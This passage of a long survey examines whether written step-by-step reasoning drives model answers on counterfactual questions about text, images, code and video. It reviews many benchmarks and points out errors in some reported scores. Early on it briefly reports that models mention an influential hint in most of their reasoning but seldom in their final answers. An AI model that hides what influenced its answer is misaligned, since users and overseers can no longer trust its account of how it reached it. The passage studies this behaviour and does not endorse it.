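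The written steps are more likely to affect the answer on the lunch problem, but even there a model might write out the fee of 50 cents a tray and still get its answer by scaling up the old bill. Changing the written fee to 60 cents would help show whether the model uses it. If it does, it should now answer $649.88. If it still answers $648.78 and doesn't mention the change, the written fee didn't determine the total.

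Joishy and colleagues came closest to such a test on counterfactual premises when they removed sentences from a model's reasoning, but they didn't measure whether the final answer changed.

### Reading a summary

Users of commercial models often see only a summary of the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* left out OpenAI's reasoning models because, as of early 2025, the company had never shown their raw reasoning. Even if the raw reasoning is an accurate record, a summary may misrepresent it. The summary could leave out the professor's opinion, or turn a wrong start and a correction into one smooth argument.

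Text meant for the user can leave out much of what appears in the reasoning. In Young's results, a rough keyword count found that the twelve models mentioned an influential hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Final answers aren't summaries, and a good summary might keep more, but someone who read only the answers would have greatly underestimated how often the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning.

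A user who sees only a summary can change the question but can't cut, corrupt or replace the steps behind the summary. For example, they can ask about the daycare fines several times with the professor's opinion and several times without it, or ask both the question and its reverse, and see whether the answers change.

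## Text, images, symbols and code compared

The gains on base-nine sums and policy questions come from different models, prompts and scoring rules, so comparing them reveals little about whether written steps help more with some kinds of input than others. Yang and colleagues use the same procedure for all eleven of their datasets. Three contain only text, three combine text with images, two use numbers and other symbols, and three use program code. The team also breaks each question into four stages to find out where models go wrong.

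### Four stages of one question

Their example is the low-income student who scored 78 without tutoring. What would the score have been with tutoring?

1. *Identify the variables.* Tutoring is the exposure, the thing that the question supposes to be different. Income is a covariate, a background factor that may affect everything else. Study time is the mediator, and the exam score is the outcome.
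2. *Build the causal graph.* Income affects tutoring, study time and the score. Tutoring affects study time and the score, and study time affects the score. That makes six arrows.
3. *Spot the supposed change.* Tutoring goes from "no" to "yes".
4. *Infer the outcome.* With tutoring, study time rises to 9 hours and the score to 85.

The models did each stage on its own, with the correct results of the earlier stages in the prompt. A model that mistook income for the mediator at the first stage still began the second with the right labels. This tests each skill separately, but it probably makes the last stage easier than answering the whole question unaided.

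Yang and colleagues report plain accuracy for spotting the change, because it has one right answer. For the other stages they use F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's listed items that are right) with recall (the share of the right items that the model listed). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a model draws five arrows for the tutoring graph, which has six, and four are right, its precision is 4/5, its recall is 4/6 and its F1 is 0.73, or 73 on the scale of 0 to 100 used below. Drawing every possible arrow wouldn't help, because precision would fall.

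Models mostly scored above 90 on building the graph, and they usually identified the supposed change. But building the graph is easy once the variables have labels, because nearly all the graphs that Yang and colleagues print have the same pattern of arrows as the tutoring graph. A model could copy the pattern without thinking about causes. For the sum 14 + 57, the pattern includes an arrow from "14" to the number base, which wrongly implies that the digits determine the base.

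### Where the models fail

The table gives GPT-5's F1 scores on seven of the sets. The "actual" columns are from the first stage and the "supposed" columns from the last.

| Dataset | Input | Actual exposure | Actual mediator | Supposed mediator | Supposed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS (everyday what-ifs) | Text | 92.3 | 87.4 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| Arithmetic in other bases | Symbols | 88.2 | 82.1 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
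| MalAlgoQA (faulty methods) | Text, symbols | 84.1 | 79.2 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| CVQA-Count (counting objects) | Text, image | 74.7 | 69.6 | 79.2 | 72.0 |
| COCO (matching captions) | Text, image | 72.8 | 67.3 | 77.8 | 70.1 |
| HumanEval-Exe (program output) | Code | 69.3 | 63.2 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Open-Critic (writing code) | Code | 71.7 | 66.3 | 75.3 | 69.4 |

Mediators are harder to find than exposures because the text often leaves them out. One CRASS question is what would have happened if a woman had not opened a treasure chest. The exposure is in the question, but the model has to infer the mediator, a lock. GPT-5 did better on the hypothetical mediator than on the actual one, probably because the prompt for the last stage contained the actual one.

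All seven models scored higher on the text sets than on the image and code sets when they had to infer the outcome. The sets also differ in their tasks, so these scores don't by themselves show that images and code make hypothetical reasoning harder. CRASS questions involve a hypothetical change to a simple event. COCO pairs two captions with two images, such as a bear with grass behind it and a bear with deer behind it, so a model can match them without considering a hypothetical.

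The counting questions in particular are poor evidence that reading the image was the obstacle. In the printed example, a photograph shows one plate, and the question is how many there would be if somebody added two. By the last stage, the prompt contains the original count, so the model only has to add 2 to 1. Some questions in the set are less direct, but GPT-5's score of 72.0 at this stage is still surprisingly low.

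Smaller models don't fit the pattern either. Qwen-VL with 8 billion parameters scored lower on a hard text task than on an image task. It scored 9.3 on CLOMO, a text set in which the model rewrites an argument so that it depends on a different premise, and 11.8 on the outcomes of the image-based counting questions.

In *MindEdit-Bench*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) show how much accuracy depends on the task when the kind of input stays the same. They asked fifteen vision-language models six types of question about smartphone photographs of rooms, with 8 to 24 answer options per question. The models' average accuracy ranged from 8% to 31% across question types, while people scored 81–97%. Two of the types involve imagining that somebody moves an object. But models were also close to chance on one type that leaves every object in place and asks where things would be from another viewpoint.

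Some of the answer keys that Yang and colleagues print are doubtful. For 14 + 57 in base eight, the key lists converting to base ten and back as the mediator, although carrying column by column is just as valid. Another key describes a bug in which a loop runs up to 99 instead of 9. The bug adds combinations of digits, but according to the key it makes the program miss some. Yang and colleagues also don't explain how they decided whether a differently worded mediator counts as correct.

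The scores are also oddly regular. On all eleven sets, Llama 4 Scout scores 6.3 to 6.7 points lower on the outcome than on the supposed mediator, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's gaps fall in the same range. The gaps would normally vary more across tasks as different as treasure chests and faulty code. Yang and colleagues don't comment on this.

They suggest that limited working memory makes mediators hard to infer. On code with several linked steps, the mediator score of OpenAI's o4-mini was 72.2 when the relevant variables came one step earlier, 63.5 at two steps and 9.7 at three. But with CoIn, several models correctly answered about 90% of CounterBench questions, which involve five to nine events. The sharp drop at three steps may therefore have more to do with this test than with a general limit on memory.

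### What step-by-step prompting added

Yang and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on six of the sets with o4-mini, Qwen3-VL, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows averages across the four models. The first column of numbers gives the outcome score without the prompt, and the others give gains in points.

| Dataset | Input | Outcome before | Gain, actual mediator | Gain, supposed mediator | Gain, outcome |
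|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS | Text | 74.7 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| CLOMO | Text | 72.3 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| CVQA-Count | Text, image | 56.0 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| COCO | Text, image | 53.6 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| MalAlgoQA | Text, symbols | 63.1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Open-Critic | Text, code | 50.9 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Individual models gained 2 to 5 points on the outcome and 3.5 to 8.3 points on the actual mediator. Image counting gained about as much as the text sets, although it started 16 to 19 points lower. Caption matching gained less, about the same as code. The gains on the two image sets differed more from each other than the gain on counting did from the gain on either text set, so the kind of input has a clearer effect on the level of accuracy than on the gain.

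The steps helped more with text if we measure each gain as a share of the possible improvement. The prompt closed about 15% of the distance to a perfect score on the two text sets, 9% on image counting and 5% on caption matching. With only two image sets and no confidence intervals for the gains, this difference could easily come from the particular tasks rather than from the use of text or images.

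The step-by-step instruction may have been redundant for three of the four models, because Qwen3-VL was the "Thinking" version and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason without being told to. If the steps themselves were responsible for the gains, Llama 4 Scout, the only one that doesn't reason by default, should have gained much more than the others. But it gained 4.2 points on CRASS and 4.5 on image counting, while Qwen3-VL gained 4.1 and 4.4. Perhaps Scout already wrote out some steps under the ordinary prompt, or perhaps the new prompt helped for another reason, such as repeating the task.

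The experiments probably didn't run exactly as described, which adds to the doubt. The published settings, supposedly used in all the experiments, include a line break as a signal to stop generating text. With that setting, a model would stop after one line, before it could write several lines of reasoning or fill in the multi-line answer form in the prompt.

### Voting and branching

Yang and colleagues also tested two ways to improve step-by-step reasoning. Self-consistency is the voting method described earlier, here used with five answers. In tree-of-thought prompting, the model proposes several steps, scores them, and continues from the promising ones.

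Self-consistency raised the outcome score more than a single chain of thought did in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Tree-of-thought beat the single chain for all four models on CRASS, COCO, MalAlgoQA and Open-Critic, but did worse for all four on CLOMO and image counting.

Yang and colleagues use the example of a person who collapses while running a marathon to explain why a wider search can hurt. The expected mediator is dehydration. Models gave this answer with a single chain of thought and with self-consistency, but with tree-of-thought they output "lack of training" or "overexertion". Yang and colleagues call this overthinking, since the text doesn't directly support either cause.

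However, dehydration isn't in the text either, and overexertion seems a reasonable guess about someone who collapses during a marathon. The scoring method may also be at fault. It ranked the candidates by how closely their wording resembled the original task, not by whether the cause was right. "Overexertion" could score well because it is close in meaning to running a marathon. A search over many branches needs a good way to choose between them, and DoVerifier-style checks aren't available for a sentence about a runner.

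### An object detector for images

If a model has trouble finding the variables in a photograph, another program can find them first. Yang and colleagues used Grounding DINO, a program that locates objects in images, to list the objects and mask the irrelevant background. The model then turned the list into a description. For example, it could turn "woman", "knife" and "apple" into "a woman cuts an apple with a knife".

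The reported improvements are large for counting and smaller for caption matching. Qwen3-VL's score for finding the exposure rose from 68.9 to 90.8 on the counting questions and from 67.2 to 76.1 on COCO. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 65.8 to 83.9 on the counting questions and from 62.6 to 69.5 on COCO.

Some of the other figures are impossible because they imply scores above 100. Llama 4 Scout's baseline for finding the exposure on CRASS was 88.5, and its reported gain from a similar aid for text was 15.2, which adds up to 103.7. The totals also exceed 100 on CLOMO (87.1 + 21.0) and on image counting (73.6 + 32.0). Reading the gains as percentages of the baseline doesn't solve the problem, since 88.5 increased by 15.2% is still about 102.

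A better image description from the detector improved the final answer only slightly, raising outcome scores on COCO by 1.2 to 1.9 points. But the results that include this range appear to contain another mistake. They list outcome gains from better prompting on CRASS of 7.4, 7.9 and 6.8 for Qwen3-VL, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are exactly the gains reported elsewhere for the *actual mediator*. The outcome gains reported there were 4.1, 4.2 and 3.2.

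The scores without aids are therefore the most reliable part of the study, mainly for their broad order. The gains from chain-of-thought prompting are possible and fairly consistent, which is some evidence of a small benefit, but they aren't enough to rank the input types. The tool gains for Llama 4 Scout are unusable, and the other tool gains need independent confirmation.

### The same question as text and as an image

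Researchers can separate the effect of the input format from that of the task by asking the same question in two forms. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as pictures of that text. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 93.6% of school mathematics questions correctly from text and 30.7% from pictures.

The model could read the pictures well, since it scored 94.8% when it first copied out the words and then solved the problem from its own copy. The difference was in the length of its replies, which averaged 617 characters for text and 32 for pictures. Thirty-two characters leave room for an answer but very little working.

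Sun and colleagues then trained the model to respond to the pictures with the reasoning it had written for the text versions. Its accuracy on pictures rose to 92.7%, which is strong evidence that the missing steps caused most of the drop. Training only the part of the model that processes images raised accuracy to 85.3%, so the tendency to skip steps may begin with how the model represents the picture.

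If a model skips its reasoning whenever it sees an image, its ordinary reply to an image question is close to a direct answer, while its ordinary reply to a text question already contains steps. A step-by-step prompt would then have more to add for images than for text, which matters when comparing gains. Yang and colleagues don't report the length of the replies, so we can't tell whether this affected their results.

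Not every model behaves this way. GPT-5.2 scored 95.8% from text and 96.5% from pictures on the same mathematics problems. Changing only the font in the pictures could shift accuracy by up to 38 points. On pages from real scientific articles, most of the models did better with images than with text.

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced individual words in exam questions, such as "cards" or "gas tank", with pictures of those things. Accuracy fell for all 42 models they tested, by 19.6 points on average. The drop was 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others.

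They also tried chain-of-thought prompting on three models that don't reason by default. It raised accuracy on both text and pictures, but the gain was about 3 points larger on text for Qwen3-VL-4B and about 3 points larger on pictures for the 8-billion-parameter version. Yang and colleagues' gains also showed no clear pattern, but this is a much better comparison.

Training a model to reason may help more with pictures than with text. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-4B scored 18 points higher than the ordinary version on text and 26 points higher on pictures. However, the two versions may differ in other ways, and the text scores had less room to rise.

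Some of the drop probably comes from the pictures themselves. Two people picked the intended word from four options for 92% and 89% of the pictures they saw, so a few were ambiguous. Hua and colleagues also kept only questions that an older Gemini model had answered correctly as text. However, most models lost little accuracy when the picture showed the written word instead of the thing it named, so the main difficulty was recognising the things in the pictures.

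Switching from text to images also lowers scores more on some types of question than on others. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares ordinary text with text shown as an image. One model, Ovis2.5-9B, lost 1.0 point on perception questions and 9.4 on questions that required reasoning. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost 1.3 and 13.3 points, even though it is a reasoning model.

### Correcting a false step

An image can also make it harder for a model to correct its own reasoning. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) began the model's reasoning with a false sentence about a picture and let the model continue. They repeated the test with a written description in place of the picture. In one case, the picture showed a black cap and the inserted sentence described the cap as red. Kimi-VL answered "red" when it had the picture and "black" when it had the description.

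The experiment used only questions that the model could answer correctly without the false sentence. The table shows how often, on average, ten reasoning models recovered and gave the right answer.

| Questions | Evidence as an image | Evidence as text |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics | 78% | 87% |

The false sentence caused most of these failures. When Lyu and colleagues began the reasoning with a neutral sentence instead, the models still answered 94% of the questions about everyday scenes correctly. All ten models except Qwen3.6-35B recovered more often from text on those questions.

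The text test is easier than the picture test because the description states the colour of the cap. The model only has to notice that two sentences disagree, whereas with a picture it has to look again and put what it sees into words. But hypothetical questions about photographs have the same difficulty. If a model starts by wrongly writing that the television is already off, it may reason correctly from that mistake and conclude that switching it off would change nothing.

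*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with evidence that contradicts what they know, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. The evidence was either an image or a matching sentence, and the prompt told the model to rely on it or to ignore it. Models followed these instructions far more reliably when the evidence was text, and the difference was larger in bigger models.

Li and colleagues also have evidence that models sometimes fail even when they have encoded the relevant detail of an image. Three small models almost always failed on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. But when the researchers redrew the pictures from the models' internal representations, the altered number was still there in 93–98% of cases, so the information had reached the end of the network without the models using it.

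Even carefully matched text and images are never fully equivalent. *SEAM* (2025) gives the example of chess notation, which records whether a player may still castle, while a picture of the board doesn't. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) found that models answered inconsistently across text, images and mixtures of the two, even after allowing for mistakes in reading the words.

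None of these matched experiments uses questions about what would follow from a supposed change while also varying whether the model reasons. A direct test would give each model the question about the living room and the television with either the photograph or a description, and with reasoning on or off. This would measure the gain from reasoning separately for each form. The description would need to be written carefully, because "A dim room with the television on and the lamp off" already picks out everything that matters, while someone looking at the photograph has to notice the lamp.

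## Questions that suppose a change to a picture

Suppose a photograph shows two cats, one asleep on a rug and one on a television screen, and a model is asked how many cats there would be if the television were off. To answer correctly that there would be one, the model has to detect both cats, identify one as an image on the screen, and infer that turning off the television would remove it. A model that answers "two" may have misread the picture, for example by identifying the screen as a window, or it may have failed to apply the supposition and just counted the cats.

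*What If the TV Was Off?* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) describes C-VQA, a test that includes a question like this. The test was made by adding suppositions to 3,144 ordinary questions about photographs. Some questions add or remove a stated number of objects. Others, like the one about the cats, change the count indirectly. The rest have yes-or-no answers that the supposition is meant to reverse, such as whether a sleeping cat would be asleep if somebody woke it. Other researchers alter the picture itself, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg, and ask an ordinary question about it.

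The scores of ViperGPT, a system that writes a short program to query the image, help to distinguish errors in reading the image from errors in reasoning about the supposition. Adding the supposition lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 71.4% on simple counting and from 78.6% to 30.2% on indirect counting. ViperGPT could evidently find objects and add or subtract a number, but it often failed to work out which objects the supposition would remove. On the yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 28.2%, well below chance, as we would expect if the program often ignored the supposition.

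C-VQA includes drawings of flowers scattered over coloured polygons, with questions about removing some of the flowers. ViperGPT often wrote a correct program for these questions but still failed, because it had no tool for checking whether a flower was inside a polygon.

### Early tests of step-by-step prompts

Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions they gave four models. The table shows the models' accuracy, in percent, on the questions with suppositions, before and after the addition.

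| Model | Simple counting | Indirect counting | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 41.7 → 34.2 | 39.7 → 33.7 | 61.8 → 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | 25.9 → 21.4 | 29.1 → 24.5 | 46.7 → 46.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.0 → 41.7 | 41.2 → 42.2 | 60.7 → 60.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 30.7 → 29.7 | 29.4 → 24.9 | 49.3 → 47.5 |

Only LLaVA improved, by no more than a point. MiniGPT-v2 lost even more on the original versions of the indirect counting questions (11 points), so the prompt seems to have hurt its answers in general. InstructBLIP lost more when the question included a supposition. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by 11 points with a supposition and by 4 without one.

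These models are small and old, and their scores don't show whether they wrote any steps, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In *Eyes Can Deceive*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave seven models two-choice questions about imagined changes to the number, colour, size, shape or direction of things in a photograph, or to how the world works. The prompts contained either no solved example, one example with the steps written out, or, to control for the effect of seeing an example at all, one with only the answer.

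Adding reasoning steps to the example made almost no difference, changing accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.1 points across all seven models. BLIP2 averaged 58.4% with no example, 44.0% with an example that gave only the answer, and 44.7% with one that included the steps, so its drop came from the example rather than the steps. InstructBLIP's scores followed the same pattern.

The scoring may partly explain this. Li and colleagues counted whichever option the model assigned the higher probability as its answer. If they compared the options without first having the model write out its reasoning, it read the steps in the example but wrote none of its own. They do, however, print some steps written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, which are fluent but illogical.

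Training had a much larger effect than prompting. *Look before you decide* (2025), a later version of the same paper, proposed Active Deduction, which trains a model to write out a structured deduction when a question contains a supposition. Li and colleagues reported that it raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 61.5% to 74.2%. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 80.6% on counting, but only from 57.0% to 59.8% on direction. They attributed the small gain on direction to the model's poor perception of it, which would limit how much the reasoning steps could help. The training also gave the model practice at questions containing suppositions, which may explain some of the improvement.

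### Moving a nightstand

Yu and colleagues' MindEdit-Bench, on which models scored far below people, asks about changes to real rooms. The researchers took smartphone photographs of 120 indoor scenes that had never been public, and showed the models three photographs at a time. A program estimated each object's position in three dimensions and wrote the questions. Human annotators then checked the questions, corrected some answers and rejected ambiguous questions.

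In two of the six tasks, the model has to suppose that somebody moves an object. Nobody actually made the move, so no photograph shows the answer. In one task, the model has to say where the object would end up relative to another object. In the other, it has to choose the move that would bring the object into or out of view in a different photograph.

One question of the first kind asks where a nightstand would be relative to a sofa if it were 3.5 metres closer to the camera. Each answer option combines one of eight directions with a range of distances. In a made-up example, the nightstand's centre starts 2.5 metres to the right of the sofa's centre and 3.5 metres further from the camera.

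1. Locate both objects in the room. The nightstand is 2.5 metres to the right and 3.5 metres further away.
2. Apply the move. 3.5 − 3.5 = 0, so the nightstand is now level with the sofa.
3. Find the direction, which is "to the right".
4. Find the gap between the two surfaces. If the sofa extends 1 metre from its centre and the nightstand 0.25 metres, the gap is 1.25 metres. The answer is "to the right, about 1–2 m".

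A model that misjudges the depth in the first step might think that the nightstand is only 2 metres further away than the sofa. The same subtraction then puts the nightstand 1.5 metres closer to the camera, and the model answers "toward the camera and to the right". The model applied the supposition correctly, but writing out the subtraction can't correct a distance that it misread from the photograph.

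The errors suggest that this step often fails. The fifteen models were right 7.4% of the time when the correct direction was straight toward or away from the camera, compared with 18.0% when it was directly left or right. When they were wrong, they picked a neighbouring direction 1.7 times as often as they would by choosing at random, and the opposite direction 0.6 times as often. However, accuracy was highest (24.3%) for diagonal directions, which also depend on depth, so either depth is only part of the problem or the models favour diagonal answers.

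The second step can also fail. Accuracy was 21.8% on questions where the object moved in a straight line and 13.5% on questions where it swung around another object, which take more geometry to answer.

Some small models' answers to the visibility questions seem to have depended little on the questions themselves. One version of SenseNova chose "none of the above" 95.1% of the time, although that was correct for only 14.2% of the questions.

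The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 36.9% and 40.2% on the two tasks with moved objects, compared with 80.8% and 87.0% for the majority vote of three people. Those people came from the same annotation service as the checkers, who had corrected the answers to about a quarter of the final questions. This may have raised the human scores a little, but it can't explain a gap of more than 40 points.

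### How much the steps helped

Yu and colleagues asked four of the models first for a single letter and then for step-by-step reasoning followed by a letter. The first six rows of the table give the gain in percentage points, and the last two give the percent accuracy over all the questions.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pair of objects | −2.0 | −1.0 | +5.7 | +9.9 |
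| Movement of the camera | −0.3 | +0.2 | +8.3 | +13.5 |
| Imagined viewpoint, one photograph | +1.2 | +3.4 | +1.6 | +10.4 |
| Imagined viewpoint, several photographs | +11.8 | +2.4 | −0.4 | +6.7 |
| Moved object, new position | −0.2 | +3.4 | +9.6 | +12.4 |
| Moved object, visibility | −4.1 | +3.1 | +10.6 | +23.6 |
| *Overall, letter only* | 34.6 | 25.4 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| *Overall, step by step* | 35.8 | 27.4 | 25.0 | 30.1 |

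GPT-5.4's accuracy on the visibility questions rose from 17.2% to 40.8%, while Gemini's fell slightly. Models that did worse when answering with a single letter generally gained more from the steps.

Hidden reasoning could explain this pattern. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they switched off the models' reasoning modes, and if Gemini was already reasoning, the step-by-step prompt would have added little.

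Yu and colleagues also argue that written steps help most when a task divides naturally into operations, such as applying the move and then judging the new position. The average gain, excluding GPT-5.4's unusually large gains, was 3.7 points for moved objects, 3.3 for imagined viewpoints and 1.8 for the two tasks that require only perception.

The figure for imagined viewpoints depends heavily on Gemini's 11.8-point gain on one task. Without it, the average gain for viewpoints is 1.6 points, and shuffling the answer options changed Gemini's score on that task by 5 points. The result for moved objects is more robust. With GPT-5.4 included, the gain is 7.3 points for moved objects, 4.6 for viewpoints and 4.3 for perception. This is some evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps more with imagining a change to a picture than with perceiving what it shows, although it comes from only four models,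 and Gemini is an exception.

### Imagining the result and seeing it

Showing the model the result separates the two more cleanly. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses videos of robots moving objects on a table. In the first test, the model receives the scene before the move, a description of the move and a question about the outcome, such as which object would be closest to the one that moved. In the second, it receives the scene after the move and the same question, so it doesn't have to predict the outcome.

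Qwen3-VL-8B answered 42.7% of questions correctly when it had to imagine the outcome and 55.7% when it could see it. Since it was still wrong about 44% of the time when it could see the outcome, having to imagine it doesn't explain most of the model's errors. For two much stronger models, having to imagine the outcome lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points (GPT-6 Astra) and 5.0 points (Claude Fable 5.1).

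These two models also beat people at imagining the outcome. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.9%, compared with 77.2% for people. In simulated homes, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2% and people scored 64.2%, but the human score comes from only 120 answers, too few to tell which is better.

This is a big change from MindEdit-Bench, where the best model was more than 50 points behind people. Some of it comes from easier questions rather than better models. The questions about robot videos have fewer options (guessing gets about 38%), coloured dots mark the objects, and the model has to understand one picture instead of three.

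In the simulated homes, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 54.6% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60.2% at the highest. It rose from 19.0% to 39.7% on counting nearby objects and from 56.5% to 73.9% on judging whether one object would hide another, but stayed at 98.0% on questions about left and right and at 23.3% on naming the three closest objects. On the real tabletops, Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 85.3% to 88.9%. Again, the lowest setting may still include some reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe the gains from written reasoning as inconsistent.

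Liu and colleagues tested a picture instead of a paragraph as the intermediate step, and accuracy fell. They used PSI-0.6, a model that can generate images as well as answer questions. After training on their simulated scenes, it got 73.1% right when it answered directly and 50.7% when it first generated a picture of the outcome. The generated pictures had lost details that the questions were about.

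Even an accurate picture of the changed scene doesn't always improve a model's answers. *Representing the Unseen* (2026) tested models on questions that suppose the viewer has moved, and gave them the true view from the new position. Accuracy rose overall, but GPT-6.1-sol's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 58.2% on questions about which object was farthest away.

A model can also turn the picture into numbers. An example in *WM-VLM* (2026) asks what a shape made of cubes would look like after half a turn. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3.8-27B wrote down the coordinates of each cube, rotated them and found the matching option. Once it had the coordinates, the rest was arithmetic, which written steps are good for. Exact coordinates are easy to give for a few cubes, but much harder to estimate for a nightstand in a photograph.

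### Supplying the steps for a video

A question about a video can suppose a change to an event or to the order of events. *Reasoning is All You Need for Video Generalization* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called COVER, which has 2,923 pairs of questions. Each pair has one ordinary question and one with a supposition. In one video, a boy blows up a balloon and then lets the air out. The second question asks whether he would blow it up before letting the air out if the sequence were reversed, and the answer is no.

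Each question also comes with smaller questions that lead to the answer. In this example, they are which action would come first in the reversed video and which would come later. This let Zhou and colleagues compare steps a model writes itself with steps people wrote for it. The table shows percent accuracy on the questions with suppositions.

| Model | No steps requested | Model's own steps | Supplied sub-questions | Sub-questions with answers |
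|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 68.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 59.5 | 60.4 | 58.3 | 68.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 56.0 | 56.2 | 53.5 | 63.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 57.8 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| VideoLLaMA3-8B | 51.3 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 51.9 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.9 | 50.4 | 45.7 | 50.9 |

Five of the seven models did better when they wrote their own steps, but only GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL-7B gained more than 2 points. The supplied sub-questions lowered accuracy for five models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a human breakdown of the problem may not suit the way a model approaches it, or may introduce distracting patterns. A simpler possible explanation is that models get a sub-question wrong and then build on the mistake.

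Supplying the answers as well raised accuracy by 7 to 17 points for GPT-4o mini and the two largest open models, but by at most 4 points for the smaller ones. In the balloon example, these answers give the reversed order, so the model only has to compare it with the order in the question. Even with this help, no model got more than 68.3% right. The models must therefore make many of their mistakes after they have the facts they need.

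The link between right steps and right answers was also fairly weak. InternVL2.5-78B answered the main question correctly 62.9% of the time when it got the sub-question right and 56.7% of the time when it got the sub-question wrong. The difference was about 12 points for each of the other three models that Zhou and colleagues checked. A model that was building its answer from these steps should show a much bigger difference, although Zhou and colleagues call a correct sub-question answer a strong predictor of a correct main answer.

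Using more frames from the video didn't necessarily help either. With 64 frames instead of 2, the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 model rose from 65.3% to 68.9% on ordinary questions but fell from 44.2% to 40.1% on questions with suppositions.

### From text to video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision*, tried to teach a model to reason about video as well as it reasons about text. (Yuefei Chen also led the work on CounterBench.) Their test, CounterVQA, uses more than 700 videos of activities such as cooking, football and bicycle repair, and has three levels:

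- *Neighbouring events.* Somebody pours milk into a cup and then adds hot water to a mug. Would they have added the water without pouring the milk? Yes, because one didn't cause the other.
- *Longer chains.* Somebody opens a drawer, takes out a bowl and puts a cucumber in it. Would the cucumber be in the bowl if the drawer had stayed shut? No.
- *Events that never happened.* Would somebody have finished cooking an egg if they hadn't opened the oven? Yes, because the oven stays shut throughout the video.

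The last level tests whether the model bases its answer on the video. A model that relies on what usually happens in kitchens may answer as if somebody had opened the oven, reasoning correctly from an event that isn't in the video.

Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 60.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.5% and GPT-4o 6.2%. GPT-4o's result is hard to believe because it scored below 10% on all three levels of yes-or-no questions. Guessing would get about half of them right, and always giving the same answer would get most of the questions right on at least one level. GPT-4o's replies may have been in the wrong format, or the grading may have required a particular explanation. Either way, these scores are a poor basis for ranking the models.

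Chen and colleagues argue that models can follow causes in a written account but not in the same events on video. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 41.9% of questions correctly from the video alone and 46.7% when it also had written annotations. However, Chen and colleagues kept a question only if text-only models had answered it correctly from the video's captions, which removed about 80% of the candidate questions. This filter favours questions that are easy to answer from text, so it may have created part of the gap.

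To transfer the skill, they had a model with access to the annotations write out its reasoning. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to produce the same reasoning from the video alone. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen for reasoning that agreed with the video and with a causal graph of the events.

The first stage raised accuracy from 60.1% to 69.3%, and the second raised it to 72.6%. A version that skipped the transfer from text reached 65.9%, so the transfer seems to account for about half of the improvement. The same training barely helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy rose from 8.3% to 9.3%. When asked whether an event had happened, that model was right 98.2% of the time, so Chen and colleagues attribute its low score to poor reasoning rather than poor perception, although the score is as suspiciously low as GPT-4o's.

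A model that answered "yes" to everything could get as much as 73% on CounterVQA. According to the instructions for writing the questions, the right answer is "yes" at the first level and usually at the third, and these two levels make up 73% of the test. Overall accuracy alone can't rule out this strategy, but the trained Qwen3-VL-8B also got 71.6% on the longer chains, where the answer should be "no", so it wasn't just answering "yes" every time.

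Chen and colleagues didn't compare direct answers with step-by-step ones, so the improvement shows that the training helped, but not whether the steps did. The printed replies suggest that the training made the reasoning describe the video more accurately, though not necessarily the process that produced the answer. Asked whether somebody could have finished cooking noodles without kneading the dough, the untrained model said no and described the cook kneading it. The trained model listed what the cook did, found no kneading, and said yes.

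## When written reasoning loses track of the image

When a model works out a sum in base nine, the question and the reasoning are both text, so it can copy digits exactly. When it reasons about a photograph, its steps depend on its own description of the picture, which may be wrong, as with the misjudged distance to the nightstand. The model can look at the picture again while it writes, but it often relies on the description instead.

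### Where steps help and where they hurt

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on twelve kinds of task, six about perception and six about reasoning. They asked the 14 models that don't reason by default either for a direct answer or for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the average gain in percentage points from reasoning on six of the tasks.

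| Task | Gain |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | −4.8 |
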